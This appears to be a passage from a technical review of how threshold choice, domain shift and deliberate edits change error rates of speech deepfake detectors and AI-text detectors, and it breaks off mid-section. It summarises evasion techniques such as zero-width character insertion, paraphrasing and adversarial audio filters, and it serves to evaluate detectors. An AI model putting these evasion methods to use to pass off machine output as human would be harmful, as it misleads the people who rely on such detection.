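Text researchers seldom compute a detection cost, so their evidence concerns the AUROC, which can rise after an edit while detection at a fixed threshold falls. The ASVspoof 5 cost formula can still give a sense of scale. When Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters into human-written documents, the FPR of Binoculars at its fixed threshold rose from 0.8% to 62%. With the formula's weight of 1.9, those false positives alone give a detection cost of 1.17, which is higher than the cost of using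 no detector.

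## How far do error rates move before anyone attacks?

A detector's error rates can change a lot even if nobody alters the recordings or texts it checks. The threshold comes from one collection, and the items the detector later meets come from other speakers, microphones, subjects, writers and AI systems. To measure the effect, researchers set the threshold on one collection, apply it unchanged to another and count the errors. They call this *threshold transfer*. Anyone studying an attack needs this count as a baseline. If a detector already flags a third of the genuine items in a new collection, most of the false positives after an attack would have happened anyway.

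### Genuine speech from outside the benchmark

Zhou and Wang used the detector released by Tak and colleagues without modifying it. They kept the threshold from their ASVspoof 2019 recordings and applied it to the celebrity recordings in In-the-Wild and to a sample of ASVspoof 2021 DF, a challenge set whose recordings vary in codec and compression.

| Recordings | Genuine | Spoofed | EER | FPR at old threshold | FNR at old threshold |
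|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 3,300 | 28,362 | 0.21% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 19,963 | 11,816 | 11.18% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 1,149 | 29,443 | 7.92% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

On In-the-Wild, most genuine recordings score above the threshold, so the detector rejects about 15,700 of them. It misses only a few dozen fakes. It also caught nearly all the fakes on ASVspoof 2019, so an operator who checked only for missed fakes would notice nothing wrong.

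The EER of 11.2% suggests that the detector would be mediocre but usable at an oracle threshold. At the old threshold, the two error rates average 39.5%. At least 28 of those percentage points come from the threshold's position, because another threshold would bring the average down to 11.2% or less. On ASVspoof 2021 DF, the average is 17.1%, and at least 9 points come from the threshold. With the ASVspoof 5 weights, the old threshold has a detection cost of 1.50 on In-the-Wild, which is worse than using no detector.

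The exact threshold chosen on ASVspoof 2019 hardly matters. When Zhou and Wang raised it from 4.97 to 5.44 on their scale, the FPR on In-the-Wild rose from 78.7% to 80.2%. A more serious limitation is that they tested only one detector, trained on spoofed speech from six algorithms. They also did not separate the effect of ordinary compression in ASVspoof 2021 DF from that of new speakers and new voice-cloning systems, so compression may have caused some of the false positives there.

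There is little other evidence on speech. The *QBFF* detectors had a higher actDCF on In-the-Wild, but we cannot tell from that which type of error rose. Two other studies that Zhou and Wang cite applied fixed thresholds to new collections, but these contained only spoofed speech, so neither study could have detected a rise in false positives, which was by far the larger problem here.

### Text from new sources and new generators

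For text, *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* reports both error rates by source. The researchers trained detectors on HC3 PLUS, which pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, and chose each threshold on held-out data from the same collection. On new answers of this kind, balanced accuracy was 98.3% for the BERT detector and 99.5% for the RoBERTa detector. They then applied both detectors, with thresholds unchanged, to the English part of M4, which contains 12,583 human texts from five sources and 66,183 texts by eight language models.

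| Source in M4 | BERT: FPR | BERT: FNR | RoBERTa: FPR | RoBERTa: FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.9% | 15.3% | 51.6% | 10.7% |
| WikiHow | 6.6% | 31.9% | 49.2% | 20.7% |
| Reddit | 0.9% | 27.6% | 46.1% | 6.2% |
| Scientific papers | 41.5% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| Peer reviews | 0.0% | 50.2% | 0.7% | 20.7% |
| Average | 11.8% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 14.7% |

The two detectors share training examples and a rule for setting thresholds, but they misclassify different kinds of text. RoBERTa flags about half of the human text from Wikipedia, WikiHow and Reddit but none of the human text from scientific papers, where BERT has its worst FPR. This difference is almost invisible in their average balanced accuracies, 79.6% and 77.9%. A university that tested RoBERTa only on scientific papers would conclude that it produces no false positives.

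The study's best detector adds 30 handcrafted measurements, such as readability and vocabulary statistics, to a newer encoder, DeBERTa. It still has an FPR of 18.6% on M4, compared with 0.6% on HC3 PLUS answers. At the same threshold, it flags 24.4% of paragraphs from scientific papers published before 2022 and 44.5% of the roughly one million human texts in AI-Text-Detection-Pile. The FPR also varies between training runs. Over five runs that differed only in their random seed, it averaged about 20% on M4, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

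An operator's false-negative rate can rise when people switch to a newer model, even if the genuine texts stay the same and nobody tries to evade detection. The same detector missed 0.4% of answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote to the HC3 PLUS questions, but 17.3% of 1,000 answers from Gemini 3.0 Pro.

### When a fixed threshold costs almost nothing

These text results do not show how much of the damage a better threshold would have prevented. *DeBERTa-ConPara* measures this for six of its own detector configurations, including the released one. On each of four test sets, it compares the balanced accuracy at the frozen threshold with the highest that any threshold could have reached on that set.

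| Test set | Loss from freezing, released detector | Average loss, six configurations |
|---|---|---|
| HC3 PLUS answers | 0.01 points | 0.11 points |
| MAGE | 0.10 points | 0.35 points |
| M4 | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| HC3 PLUS rewrites | 2.97 points | 4.15 points |

MAGE is a collection of human texts and outputs from 27 language models. The rewrites, often called HC3-SI, are AI summaries, translations and paraphrases that keep the meaning of a human source. The worst configuration lost 13.6 points on the rewrites by keeping its threshold, while every configuration lost less than one point on the other three sets.

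A fixed threshold loses little accuracy when few items score near it. On HC3 PLUS answers and M4, balanced accuracy stays almost level over a wide range of thresholds, so a threshold chosen on other data is likely to fall in that range. On the rewrites, the scores of human and AI texts overlap much more, and balanced accuracy has a sharp peak that such a threshold can easily miss. Even there, the overlap causes more of the error than the choice of threshold does. The released detector has a balanced accuracy of 83.5% on the rewrites, and the best possible threshold would raise it only to about 86.5%.

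This test is favourable, however, because the researchers had also trained the detector on other texts from HC3 PLUS, MAGE and M4, so three of the four test sets resembled its training data. They used the rewrites only for evaluation, and freezing the threshold caused large losses there. The small losses on the other three sets are therefore weak evidence of how a frozen threshold would perform on an unfamiliar collection.

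An earlier version of the same detector shows what can happen on one. The researchers applied it to 669,008 academic texts with its threshold frozen at 0.92. Its AUROC was 99.90% and it missed only 0.02% of the AI texts, but it flagged 10.6% of the human ones. The AUROC is high enough to prove that a better threshold existed. If $J$ is the largest value of TPR minus FPR at any threshold, the ROC curve cannot rise above the line $\mathrm{TPR} = \mathrm{FPR} + J$. The area under it therefore satisfies

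$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-J)^2}{2}.$$

With an AUROC of 0.999, $J$ must be at least 0.955. Balanced accuracy at the threshold that attains $J$ is $(1+J)/2$, so some threshold achieves about 97.8% or more, compared with 94.7% at the frozen one. The effect is milder than in the In-the-Wild result, but most of the avoidable errors again fall on genuine items.

### One target, eight different false-positive rates

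Error rates also move when the threshold is chosen for a target FPR. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* set a threshold for each of eight detectors on texts from the GEN collection, aiming for an FPR of 5%. On other GEN texts, written for different prompts, the FPR stayed between 3.5% and 5.4%. On HART, another English collection, it ranged from 2.8% to 9.9%, and on the English part of DetectRL-X from 3.9% to 30.2%.

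The table gives four of the eight. Fast-DetectGPT compares the likelihood of a text under a language model with the likelihood of the tokens the model would generate at the same points. CPD, the detector the researchers propose, measures how much more likely each token becomes when a language model is given all the preceding text instead of only the preceding token. It then subtracts the increase expected from the model's own predictions.

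| Detector | FPR on GEN | FPR on HART | FPR on DetectRL-X | TPR on DetectRL-X | TPR on DetectRL-X if FPR were at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| CPD | 3.8% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 70.4% | 65.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 3.9% | 3.7% | 24.9% | 49.2% | 15.7% |
| Binoculars | 3.8% | 6.6% | 30.2% | 57.1% | 9.2% |

On DetectRL-X, five of the eight detectors had an FPR above 22%, while the other three stayed at or below 7%. All eight scored the same human texts, so the collection alone cannot explain the high rates. How far the FPR moves depends on how each detector's score responds to the new texts.

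At its GEN threshold, Binoculars catches more than half of the AI texts in DetectRL-X, up from 22.8% on GEN, but it also flags nearly a third of the human texts. Raising the threshold until the FPR was back at 5% would reduce the share of AI texts it catches to 9.2%. Log-likelihood keeps its FPR close to the target, but it is useless because it catches hardly any AI text at that rate.

A change of language can also move both rates. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* applied CPD's GEN threshold, which comes from English texts, to eight languages in DetectRL-X. The FPR ranged from 4.6% in Chinese to 11.8% in Spanish, and the FNR from 21% in French to 79% in Russian.

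Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five public detectors trained on English on Kazakh passages that predate ChatGPT. At the default threshold of 0.5, their FPRs ranged from 0% to 81.4%, and the detector with no false positives also detected no machine text. The main problem was that the detectors separated human from machine text poorly, with AUROCs between 0.29 and 0.65. Even after Ozaman set each threshold for an FPR of 1% on other Kazakh texts, no detector caught more than 1.3% of the machine text.

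### Shorter texts

Operators often set a threshold on full-length documents and then apply it to chat messages, exam answers or social media posts. Shill and Nandi tested this by cutting human and AI texts to 200, 100 and 50 words while keeping the thresholds they had set for a 1% false positive rate.

Binoculars gave stable results at every length. Fast-DetectGPT's FPR stayed at 1%, but its TPR fell from 72% to 32% at 50 words. RADAR's TPR rose from 24% to 74%, but this classifier, which was trained against a paraphrasing model, also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. A test on AI texts alone would have made RADAR look especially good at short ones.

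Training data can make a detector's error rate depend on text length. In the Kazakh data Ozaman used to train detectors, 18.5% of machine texts had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of human passages. A detector can therefore learn to treat brevity as a sign of machine authorship. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector based on the multilingual encoder mDeBERTa flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length and 24.4% when they were cut to their first 50 words.

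A stricter threshold can hide the rise in FPR on shorter passages. When Ozaman set the threshold for an FPR of 1% on full-length passages, this detector flagged only 1.0% of the 50-word ones, but a variant trained on Kazakh in both Cyrillic and Latin script still flagged 5.6%. Shortening passages can also lower the FPR. Among the public detectors in the same study, cutting human passages to 50 words lowered one detector's FPR from 81.4% to 14.2% and raised another's from 25.5% to 87.6%.

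Length also matters for scores that involve no training on labelled texts. If a score is the average of $m$ independent token values, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so the score of a 50-token text is twice as noisy as that of a 200-token text. If human texts average well below the threshold, more of the short ones will exceed it because of the extra noise. Dividing the sum of the token values by $\sqrt{m}$ instead of $m$ keeps the noise the same at every length, provided the values average about zero for human texts.

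*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* compared these two scalings of its own score, each with a threshold from GEN. On DetectRL-X, the FPR was 11.9% for the average and 6.5% for the version divided by $\sqrt{m}$. Differences in length may well explain part of the gap, although the paper did not test that directly.

Short texts also contain less evidence. With the threshold refitted at each length to keep the FPR at or below 5%, CPD detected 80% of AI texts cut to 256 tokens but only 40% of the same texts cut to 64. A separate threshold for short texts could limit false accusations, but loosening it to catch the missed AI texts would lead to more false accusations.

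### How much of the movement is chance?

Error rates would move somewhat even if the new items came from the same sources as the calibration data. The threshold is set from a limited number of genuine items, and a different sample would have given a slightly different threshold.

The size of this error does not depend on the detector. Under the percentile rule, which flags anything above the $(m-k)$-th of $m$ genuine scores, the true FPR $p$ follows a beta distribution if the items are independent and their scores vary continuously:

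$$p \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\; m-k), \qquad \mathrm{SD}(p) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. Shill and Nandi set their 1% thresholds on 720 human documents, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{720}} = 0.0037,$$

or about 0.4 percentage points. With $k = 7$, the true FPR lies between 0.5% and 2.0% in 95% of samples. The researchers' check on another 720 documents has a similar sampling error of its own. Binoculars flagged six of them, or 0.8%, which is well within what chance allows.

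The true false-positive rate varies more when the calibration set is smaller. Ozaman used 391 human passages and reports that a nominal 1% threshold has a true false-positive rate that averages 1.3% and falls between 0.4% and 2.6% in 95% of random samples. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would take about 9,900 documents.

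The same problem affects detectors of *watermarks*, statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's output so that others can recognise it. Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, calibrated such a detector on repeated splits of their data and found that its false positive rate varied substantially. They recommend that developers routinely report this variation.

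A strict FPR target also makes the TPR unstable, because the TPR then depends on a single high percentile of the human scores. Three training runs of one *DeBERTa-ConPara* configuration differed by 10.7 points in TPR at an FPR of 1%. A difference of a few points between two detectors at such a target, or between one detector's results before and after an edit, may therefore mean very little.

Chance cannot explain the largest changes in error rate. The thresholds set for a 5% FPR on GEN are based on 2,000 human texts, so the sampling error in that rate is about 0.5 percentage points. That could account for much of the spread from 3.5% to 5.4% on new GEN texts, but not for Binoculars' FPR of 30.2% on DetectRL-X. Calibrating on more GEN texts would reduce the sampling error, but Binoculars would still flag roughly 30% of the human texts in DetectRL-X.

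## What do perturbations do to speech spoofing detectors at a fixed threshold?

When a detector is tested on a new collection of recordings, the speakers, microphones and voice-cloning systems all change at once. To isolate the effect of one alteration, an experimenter has to apply only that alteration to the same recordings and keep the threshold fixed. Few speech researchers have done this. Most studies of attacks on speech detectors report only an EER or a minDCF, although these metrics sometimes set a limit on the errors at a fixed threshold.

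### Filters, noise and silence

Rubio and colleagues did keep the threshold fixed. They trained five versions of a detector that puts a graph-based classifier on top of XLS-R, as Tak and colleagues' detector does. They trained three versions on ASVspoof 2019 alone and two on both ASVspoof 2019 and the ASVspoof 5 training data. In one version, they froze the pre-trained XLS-R network and trained only the classifier.

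The versions also differ in how the researchers altered the training recordings to make the detector more robust. Three used RawBoost, which filters the waveform and adds noise to it. The other two used a broader mix, which also trims silence, adds reverberation and background noise, and simulates telephone codecs.

The researchers then altered the test recordings in 13 ways:

- **Spectral:** they removed the frequencies from 0 to 2 kHz, 2 to 5 kHz or 5 to 8 kHz, or reduced the sampling rate to 8 kHz, as on a traditional phone line.
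- **Noise and level:** they added white noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 10 and 5 dB, or reset the peak level to about 0.65 or 0.45 of the maximum.
- **Silence:** they put four seconds of silence or white noise before or after the speech.

They applied each alteration twice, once to the spoofed recordings only and once to both spoofed and genuine recordings. The table gives the relative change in detection cost on ASVspoof 2019 for three of the alterations, with the spoofed-only result first in each cell. A value of +1 means that the cost doubled.

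| Training | Clean DCF | 0–2 kHz removed | Noise at 5 dB | Four seconds of noise in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawBoost, frozen network | 0.109 | −0.34 / +15.96 | +0.54 / +4.02 | +0.81 / +0.34 |
| RawBoost | 0.004 | +14.25 / +32.99 | +5.20 / +5.07 | +65.95 / +65.29 |
| Broad mix | 0.203 | −0.35 / +8.03 | −0.05 / +1.13 | +0.42 / −0.10 |
| RawBoost, extra data | 0.006 | +6.96 / +71.43 | +1.43 / +49.66 | +18.83 / +18.39 |
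| Broad mix, extra data | 0.261 | −0.06 / +3.78 | −0.23 / +5.33 | −0.27 / +2.47 |

These ratios are misleading when comparing detectors because the clean costs differ so much. The largest increase in the table, +71.43, takes the cost from 0.006 to about 0.43. The +3.78 in the row below takes it from 0.261 to about 1.25, which is worse than using no detector. Fitting the threshold to the clean test recordings adds to the problem because it makes the clean cost as low as possible, and every change is divided by that cost.

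### Which error changed?

The study does not report FPR and FNR separately, but its two versions of each test make it possible to estimate how far each one moved. Altering only the fakes cannot change the FPR, so any change in cost comes from the FNR. Altering genuine speech as well adds the effect of the FPR:

$$\mathrm{DCF}_{\text{fakes}} - \mathrm{DCF}_{\text{clean}} = \Delta\mathrm{FNR}, \qquad \mathrm{DCF}_{\text{both}} - \mathrm{DCF}_{\text{fakes}} = b\,\Delta\mathrm{FPR}.$$

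The study uses the ASVspoof 2019 costs, which give the same weight $b$ of 1.9 as those of ASVspoof 5. For the frozen-network detector without the low frequencies, the second difference is 0.109 × (15.96 + 0.34) = 1.78. Dividing by 1.9 gives a rise in FPR of about 94 percentage points. The same calculation for the other cells gives these approximate changes, in percentage points:

| Training | 0–2 kHz removed: FPR / FNR | Noise at 5 dB: FPR / FNR | Noise in front: FPR / FNR |
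|---|---|---|---|
| RawBoost, frozen network | +94 / −4 | +20 / +6 | −3 / +9 |
| RawBoost | +4 / +6 | 0 / +2 | 0 / +26 |
| Broad mix | +90 / −7 | +13 / −1 | −6 / +9 |
| RawBoost, extra data | +20 / +4 | +15 / +1 | 0 / +11 |
| Broad mix, extra data | +53 / −2 | +76 / −6 | +38 / −7 |

Removing the low frequencies mostly causes false positives, and two of the detectors then flag nearly all genuine speech as fake. If the researchers had filtered only the fakes, the detection cost of both detectors would have fallen by about a third, and the filter would have seemed to help. Rubio and colleagues think the filter removes evidence about how the speech was made, since most of the information in speech lies at these frequencies.

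Loud noise also makes genuine speech look fake to four of the five detectors. It most affects the detector with the broad mix and extra data, even though that detector's training included background noise. It hardly affects the plain RawBoost detector.

By contrast, adding four seconds of noise before a recording usually lets more fakes through. With plain RawBoost training, the detector misses about 26% more of the fakes, while its false positive rate stays near zero. Adding silence instead has almost the same effect, so the sound of the noise is probably not the cause.

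The researchers attribute this to a *shortcut*, a cue that separates genuine from fake recordings in the training data but has nothing to do with speech synthesis. In ASVspoof 2019, the length of the silence at the start is such a cue, and for some voice-cloning systems it is nearly enough to identify the fakes. A detector that has learned to associate long silences with real people will accept a fake with added silence as genuine. Wang and colleagues randomly trimmed the silences in the ASVspoof 5 test set to remove the cue but left the training set unchanged, so adding that training data does not teach a detector to ignore silence.

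The shortcut explanation is plausible, but these detectors take only about four seconds of audio, and the paper does not explain how the researchers fitted the lengthened recordings into that window. If the added section displaced some of the speech, the detectors also had less evidence for their decisions.

The paper also describes the detectors trained with trimmed silences as fully decoupled from the shortcut, but the results for the one with extra data do not fit this description. That detector no longer passes fakes because of added silence. However, when both classes begin with four seconds of noise, it flags more genuine speech as fake. Its FPR rises by about 38 points and its cost reaches 0.91, the highest of the five.

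On ASVspoof 2021, noise in front of the fakes raises the plain RawBoost detector's FNR by about 20 points, compared with 26 on ASVspoof 2019. The relative increase in cost drops much more, from +65.95 to +0.67. The researchers explain this drop by the shorter silences in ASVspoof 2021's genuine speech, but most of it comes from dividing by a larger clean cost, 0.302 instead of 0.004.

Other changes had smaller effects. Resetting the peak level changed each detector's cost on ASVspoof 2019 by at most about 0.07. Reducing the sampling rate to 8 kHz raised the frozen-network detector's FPR by about 19 points but had little effect on the other detectors. On ASVspoof 2021, the old mobile-phone codec GSM raised the cost by up to four times its clean value, while the G.722 codec had almost no effect.

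### Noise aimed at the detector

Unlike these changes, a gradient-based attack is designed with knowledge of a particular detector, and it can succeed with a far smaller change to the audio. One independent audit tested the public AASIST model at its default threshold of 0.5. A gradient-based attack about 40 dB below the speech reversed the verdict on 91.9% of the clips it altered, while random noise of the same energy reversed 0.09%. AASIST is therefore sensitive to faint noise only when the noise has a particular shape.

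The audit also tested attacks that make genuine speech look fake. On ASVspoof 2019, a detector combining AASIST with XLS-R resisted these attacks much better than AASIST alone. On ASVspoof 5, the attacks succeeded almost every time against both detectors. But the two detectors rejected 58% and 70% of genuine speech in that dataset before any attack, so the genuine recordings that still passed may have been close to the threshold.

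Adding a second detector for attacks does not avoid the threshold problem. The audit fitted monitors to AASIST's internal activations to recognise adversarial audio. With a threshold set on untouched recordings, the best monitor raised a false alarm on 73% of recordings altered only by mp3 compression, resampling or random noise. With the threshold reset to give a 5% false-alarm rate on mp3 recordings, it caught about 61% of the attacks.

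These attacks relied on full access to the detector's weights, so they indicate the worst case. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) points out that even slight distortion can make noise fitted to one recording ineffective. A phone line might therefore disrupt such noise. The paper also notes that many earlier attacks altered the features a detector computes from the sound rather than the waveform. An attacker outside the system would have to convert the altered features back into audio, which makes these attacks much less effective.

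### What an EER says about a fixed threshold

Malafide, the adversarial filter that ASVspoof 5 later adopted, avoids some of this fragility. A single filter works on any recording from a given voice-cloning system because it weakens the frequencies where the detector finds that system's traces. Panariello and colleagues tested it on ASVspoof 2019 against AASIST, the older RawNet2, and the XLS-R detector of Tak and colleagues. The table gives the highest EER they found across seven filter lengths.

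| Filter designed against | EER of AASIST | EER of RawNet2 | EER of XLS-R detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.71% | 3.29% | 1.01% |
| AASIST | 13.87% | 23.93% | 3.63% |
| RawNet2 | 2.35% | 21.95% | 1.83% |
| XLS-R detector | 0.23% | 12.00% | 12.30% |

Although these are EERs, they reveal something about a threshold set on clean data. The researchers filtered only the fakes, so the FPR at every threshold stayed the same. At AASIST's clean EER threshold, the FPR is still 0.71%. The new EER threshold has an FPR of 13.87%, so it must be lower than the old one. Raising a threshold can only increase the number of missed fakes, so at the old threshold the FNR must be at least 13.87%. In general, if an attack alters only the fakes and raises the EER from $e$ to $e'$, then

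$$\mathrm{FNR}(\tau_{\text{clean}}) \ge e' \quad \text{while} \quad \mathrm{FPR}(\tau_{\text{clean}}) = e,$$

where $\tau_{\text{clean}}$ is the old EER threshold.

AASIST therefore misses at least 19 times as many fakes as before, and possibly far more. The researchers chose among their filters using a more direct measure, the share of fakes that passed at a cut-off of 0.5, but they published only EERs.

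Attacks transfer unevenly from one detector to another. The filter designed against AASIST degraded RawNet2 more than it degraded AASIST. Filters designed against the XLS-R detector failed on AASIST, lowering its EER below the clean value at every filter length. By the same reasoning as above, AASIST at its old threshold would miss at most 0.23% of these filtered fakes, fewer than without a filter.

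In informal listening tests, longer, stronger filters also added audible reverberation, and some degraded the voice so much that it no longer fooled the speaker verification system. When Panariello and colleagues combined each spoofing detector with speaker verification, attacks with full access to the detector raised the combined EER from 1.23% to 11.21% with AASIST, but only from 1.46% to 1.57% with the XLS-R detector.

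### Adversarial attacks in ASVspoof 5

Seven of the 16 attacks in the ASVspoof 5 test data use adversarial filters. Three use Malafide, which was designed to fool the AASIST detector. Three use Malacopula, which makes a cloned voice more convincing to a speaker verification system, and one uses both.

Wang and colleagues reported that the Malafide filter raised two baseline detectors' EERs on one modern synthesiser, from 16.4% to 50.0% for AASIST and from 22.6% to 57.6% for RawNet2. AASIST must therefore miss at least half of the filtered fakes at the threshold where its error rates were equal on the unfiltered ones.

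The other two Malafide attacks are harder to interpret because their unfiltered versions appear only in the development data, which have different speakers and no codecs. AASIST's EER was 7.1% without the filter and 32.8% with it for one attack, and 78.9% without the filter and 33.7% with it for the other.

The filtered speech sounds poor. The organisers tested how well an automatic audio-quality score alone could separate fakes from genuine speech. For the modern synthesiser, the score's EER was 43.1%, not much better than guessing. With Malafide, it fell to 9.2%, so a crude quality check would have caught most of the fakes that AASIST could not distinguish from genuine speech. But such a check would need its own threshold, and genuine phone calls can also sound poor.

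The table shows how Malacopula affects three other kinds of fake speech. The minDCF and actDCF values come from the AASIST detector that Ali and colleagues retrained.

| Fake speech | Baseline AASIST EER | Retrained AASIST minDCF | Retrained AASIST actDCF | EER of quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech | 17.6% | 0.357 | 0.924 | 30.1% |
| With Malacopula | 27.5% | 0.547 | 0.986 | 5.3% |
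| Voice conversion by diffusion | 21.0% | 0.711 | 0.994 | 9.2% |
| With Malacopula | 19.5% | 0.766 | 0.994 | 0.8% |
| Voice conversion with background noise | 31.4% | 0.857 | 0.999 | 20.9% |
| With Malacopula | 27.6% | 0.667 | 0.992 | 1.1% |

Malacopula makes the text-to-speech fakes harder to detect but the noisy voice conversion easier to detect. For the diffusion system, the two versions of AASIST give conflicting results. These mixed results are unsurprising because the filter was not designed to target spoofing detectors.

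The actDCF values can also be used to estimate what share of fakes pass at the fixed threshold. The genuine recordings and the threshold are the same for every attack, so the FPR contributes the same amount to each actDCF. Three of the 16 attacks share the highest actDCF, 1.0, probably because nearly all of their fakes pass and the FPR is close to zero. If so, each attack's actDCF is approximately its FNR, the share of its fakes that pass.

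On this reading, the retrained AASIST missed about 92% of the text-to-speech fakes before Malacopula and 99% after it. For the synthesiser that Malafide made much harder to detect, the FNR rose only from about 96% to 99.8%, because the threshold was already badly placed.

In *WeDefense*, the better detector's threshold worked on the ASVspoof 5 development data, which contain neither codecs nor adversarial filters. After calibration on those data, its actDCF was 0.047 on them and 0.224 on the test data. A weaker detector's actDCF rose from 0.283 to 0.723. The development figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers fitted the calibration to the same recordings. The test data also contain new voice-cloning systems, so the adversarial filters may have caused only a small part of the increase.

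Strong detectors with pre-trained networks have much lower error rates on these attacks. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) describes an entry with an overall EER of 5.0% and a minDCF of 0.135. Its EER was about 5% on each of the four attacks that use Malacopula, which is higher than on most other attacks but far below the baselines' EERs. Wang and colleagues report an actDCF of 0.217 over all attacks, so its threshold worked reasonably well. Neither source gives the FNR at that threshold for each attack.

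### Compression and phone calls

Codecs differ from adversarial filters in that ASVspoof 5 applied them to both genuine and spoofed recordings. They can therefore move both error rates. Ali and colleagues report their detector's results for each type of processing:

| Processing | EER | minDCF | actDCF | Cllr (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 0.383 | 0.902 | 2.62 |
| mp3 | 18.0% | 0.402 | 0.896 | 2.42 |
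| Encodec, a neural codec | 27.1% | 0.627 | 0.984 | 3.16 |
| Speex at telephone bandwidth | 29.3% | 0.711 | 0.913 | 1.58 |
| Simulated phone call | 23.7% | 0.550 | 0.864 | 1.73 |

Simulating a phone call makes the detector much worse at ranking recordings (minDCF) but slightly better at its fixed threshold (actDCF). This can happen because the detector accepts almost every fake without the phone processing. If the processing raises the scores of both real and fake speech, more fakes exceed the threshold, and catching them outweighs any new false positives. With a well-placed threshold, the same shift might make a detector reject many genuine callers.

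Encodec worsens all four measures. It was also among the hardest conditions for the challenge entries. Among those that could not use outside data, the best had a minDCF of 0.35 on Encodec recordings and the second best 0.55. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because neural codecs rebuild the waveform much as speech synthesisers do, so genuine speech that passes through one may carry similar traces. This would mean more false positives, but the published results are not enough to confirm this, because the rise in actDCF from 0.902 to 0.984 could come from a 4-point rise in FPR, an 8-point rise in FNR, or some combination of the two.

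## What do text edits do to AI-text detectors at a fixed threshold?

Speech researchers have seldom altered both genuine and AI-generated speech while keeping the threshold fixed. Shill and Nandi did this for text with nine detectors, setting each threshold to flag 1% of unedited human documents. After an edit that readers can't see, one of the detectors flagged 98% of human documents. Another edit more than halved the share of AI documents that Binoculars caught, while Binoculars flagged almost no human documents.

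### Altering both classes

Shill and Nandi used 1,440 human documents from eight kinds of writing and 720 AI documents by eleven language models, all from the RAID benchmark. Each document comes with eleven altered copies, one for each of RAID's edits. They then repeated the test on the same number of documents from DetectRL, a benchmark with four kinds of writing, four language models and six edits of its own. DetectRL has no edit that inserts only invisible characters, so they added the one from RAID.

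Seven of the nine detectors score a text from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its tokens. They are log-likelihood, log-rank (which uses each token's position in the model's list of candidates), Lastde (which treats the token likelihoods as a time series), Binoculars, and Fast-DetectGPT with three different scoring models. The other two, RADAR and a RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT answers, are trained classifiers.

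Besides the error rates at the fixed thresholds, Shill and Nandi computed two versions of the AUROC. If $S$ is the detector's score, $H$ the clean human texts, and $H_a$ and $M_a$ the human and AI texts after edit $a$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_1(a) = \mathrm{AUROC}\big(S(H),\, S(M_a)\big), \qquad \mathrm{AUROC}_2(a) = \mathrm{AUROC}\big(S(H_a),\, S(M_a)\big).$$

The first, one-sided version compares altered AI text with clean human text. The two-sided version compares altered text with altered text.

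A third measure expresses how far an edit moves the average score of a class, as a multiple of the clean gap between the two classes:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{class average after the edit} - \text{class average before it}}{\text{clean AI average} - \text{clean human average}}.$$

A shift of +1 in human text would put the average human document where the average AI document used to be.

### Paraphrasing

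RAID's paraphrases come from DIPPER, a language model trained to reword text. On RAID, paraphrasing raised the one-sided AUROC of five detectors, yet all nine caught fewer AI documents at their fixed thresholds. Five of the nine are shown here:

| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided | TPR | FPR after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 0.81 | 74% → 68% | 14% |
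| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 0.73 | 69% → 59% | 20% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.67 | 21% → 6% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.79 | 24% → 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.65 | 23% → 19% | 7% |

For Binoculars, both the rise in AUROC and the fall in TPR are statistically significant, although the 95% interval for the fall runs from 1 to 13 percentage points.

AUROC and TPR can move in opposite directions because AUROC compares AI text with all human text, whereas TPR depends on a threshold set by the top 1% of human scores. An AI document above the threshold outranks about 99% of human documents. If $q$ is the probability that a *missed* AI document outranks a random human one, then

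$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx \mathrm{TPR} + (1 - \mathrm{TPR})\,q.$$

The Binoculars results imply that $q$ rose from about 0.44 before paraphrasing to 0.80 afterwards. Before paraphrasing, the AI documents that Binoculars missed scored slightly below typical human writing. Afterwards, the missed documents scored above most human writing but still below the threshold. Paraphrasing also moved some documents from above the threshold to below it.

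The low-scoring AI documents probably come from a few language models. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on text by ChatGPT but 0.430 on text sampled from MPT, an older model. DIPPER rewrites both in its own wording, so their scores become more alike. Shill and Nandi conclude that the paraphraser leaves its own signature on a text instead of removing signs that a machine wrote it.

On DetectRL, whose AI documents come from models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant, paraphrasing raised the TPR of Binoculars from 73% to 78% and of Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo from 65% to 72%. A single pass through DIPPER is therefore an unreliable way to hide AI text. Paraphrasers built for evasion are much more effective. Shill and Nandi cite one, trained by reinforcement learning, that cut the average TPR at a 1% FPR to 0.1%.

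Human documents paraphrased by DIPPER also take on its wording, which explains why Binoculars flags 14% of them. Log-likelihood flags none, perhaps because DIPPER's output is not predictable enough to exceed that detector's very strict threshold.

### Invisible characters

RAID's edit inserts so many zero-width spaces that no run of three characters from the original remains intact, although a reader sees the same text as before. The results on RAID vary enormously between detectors:

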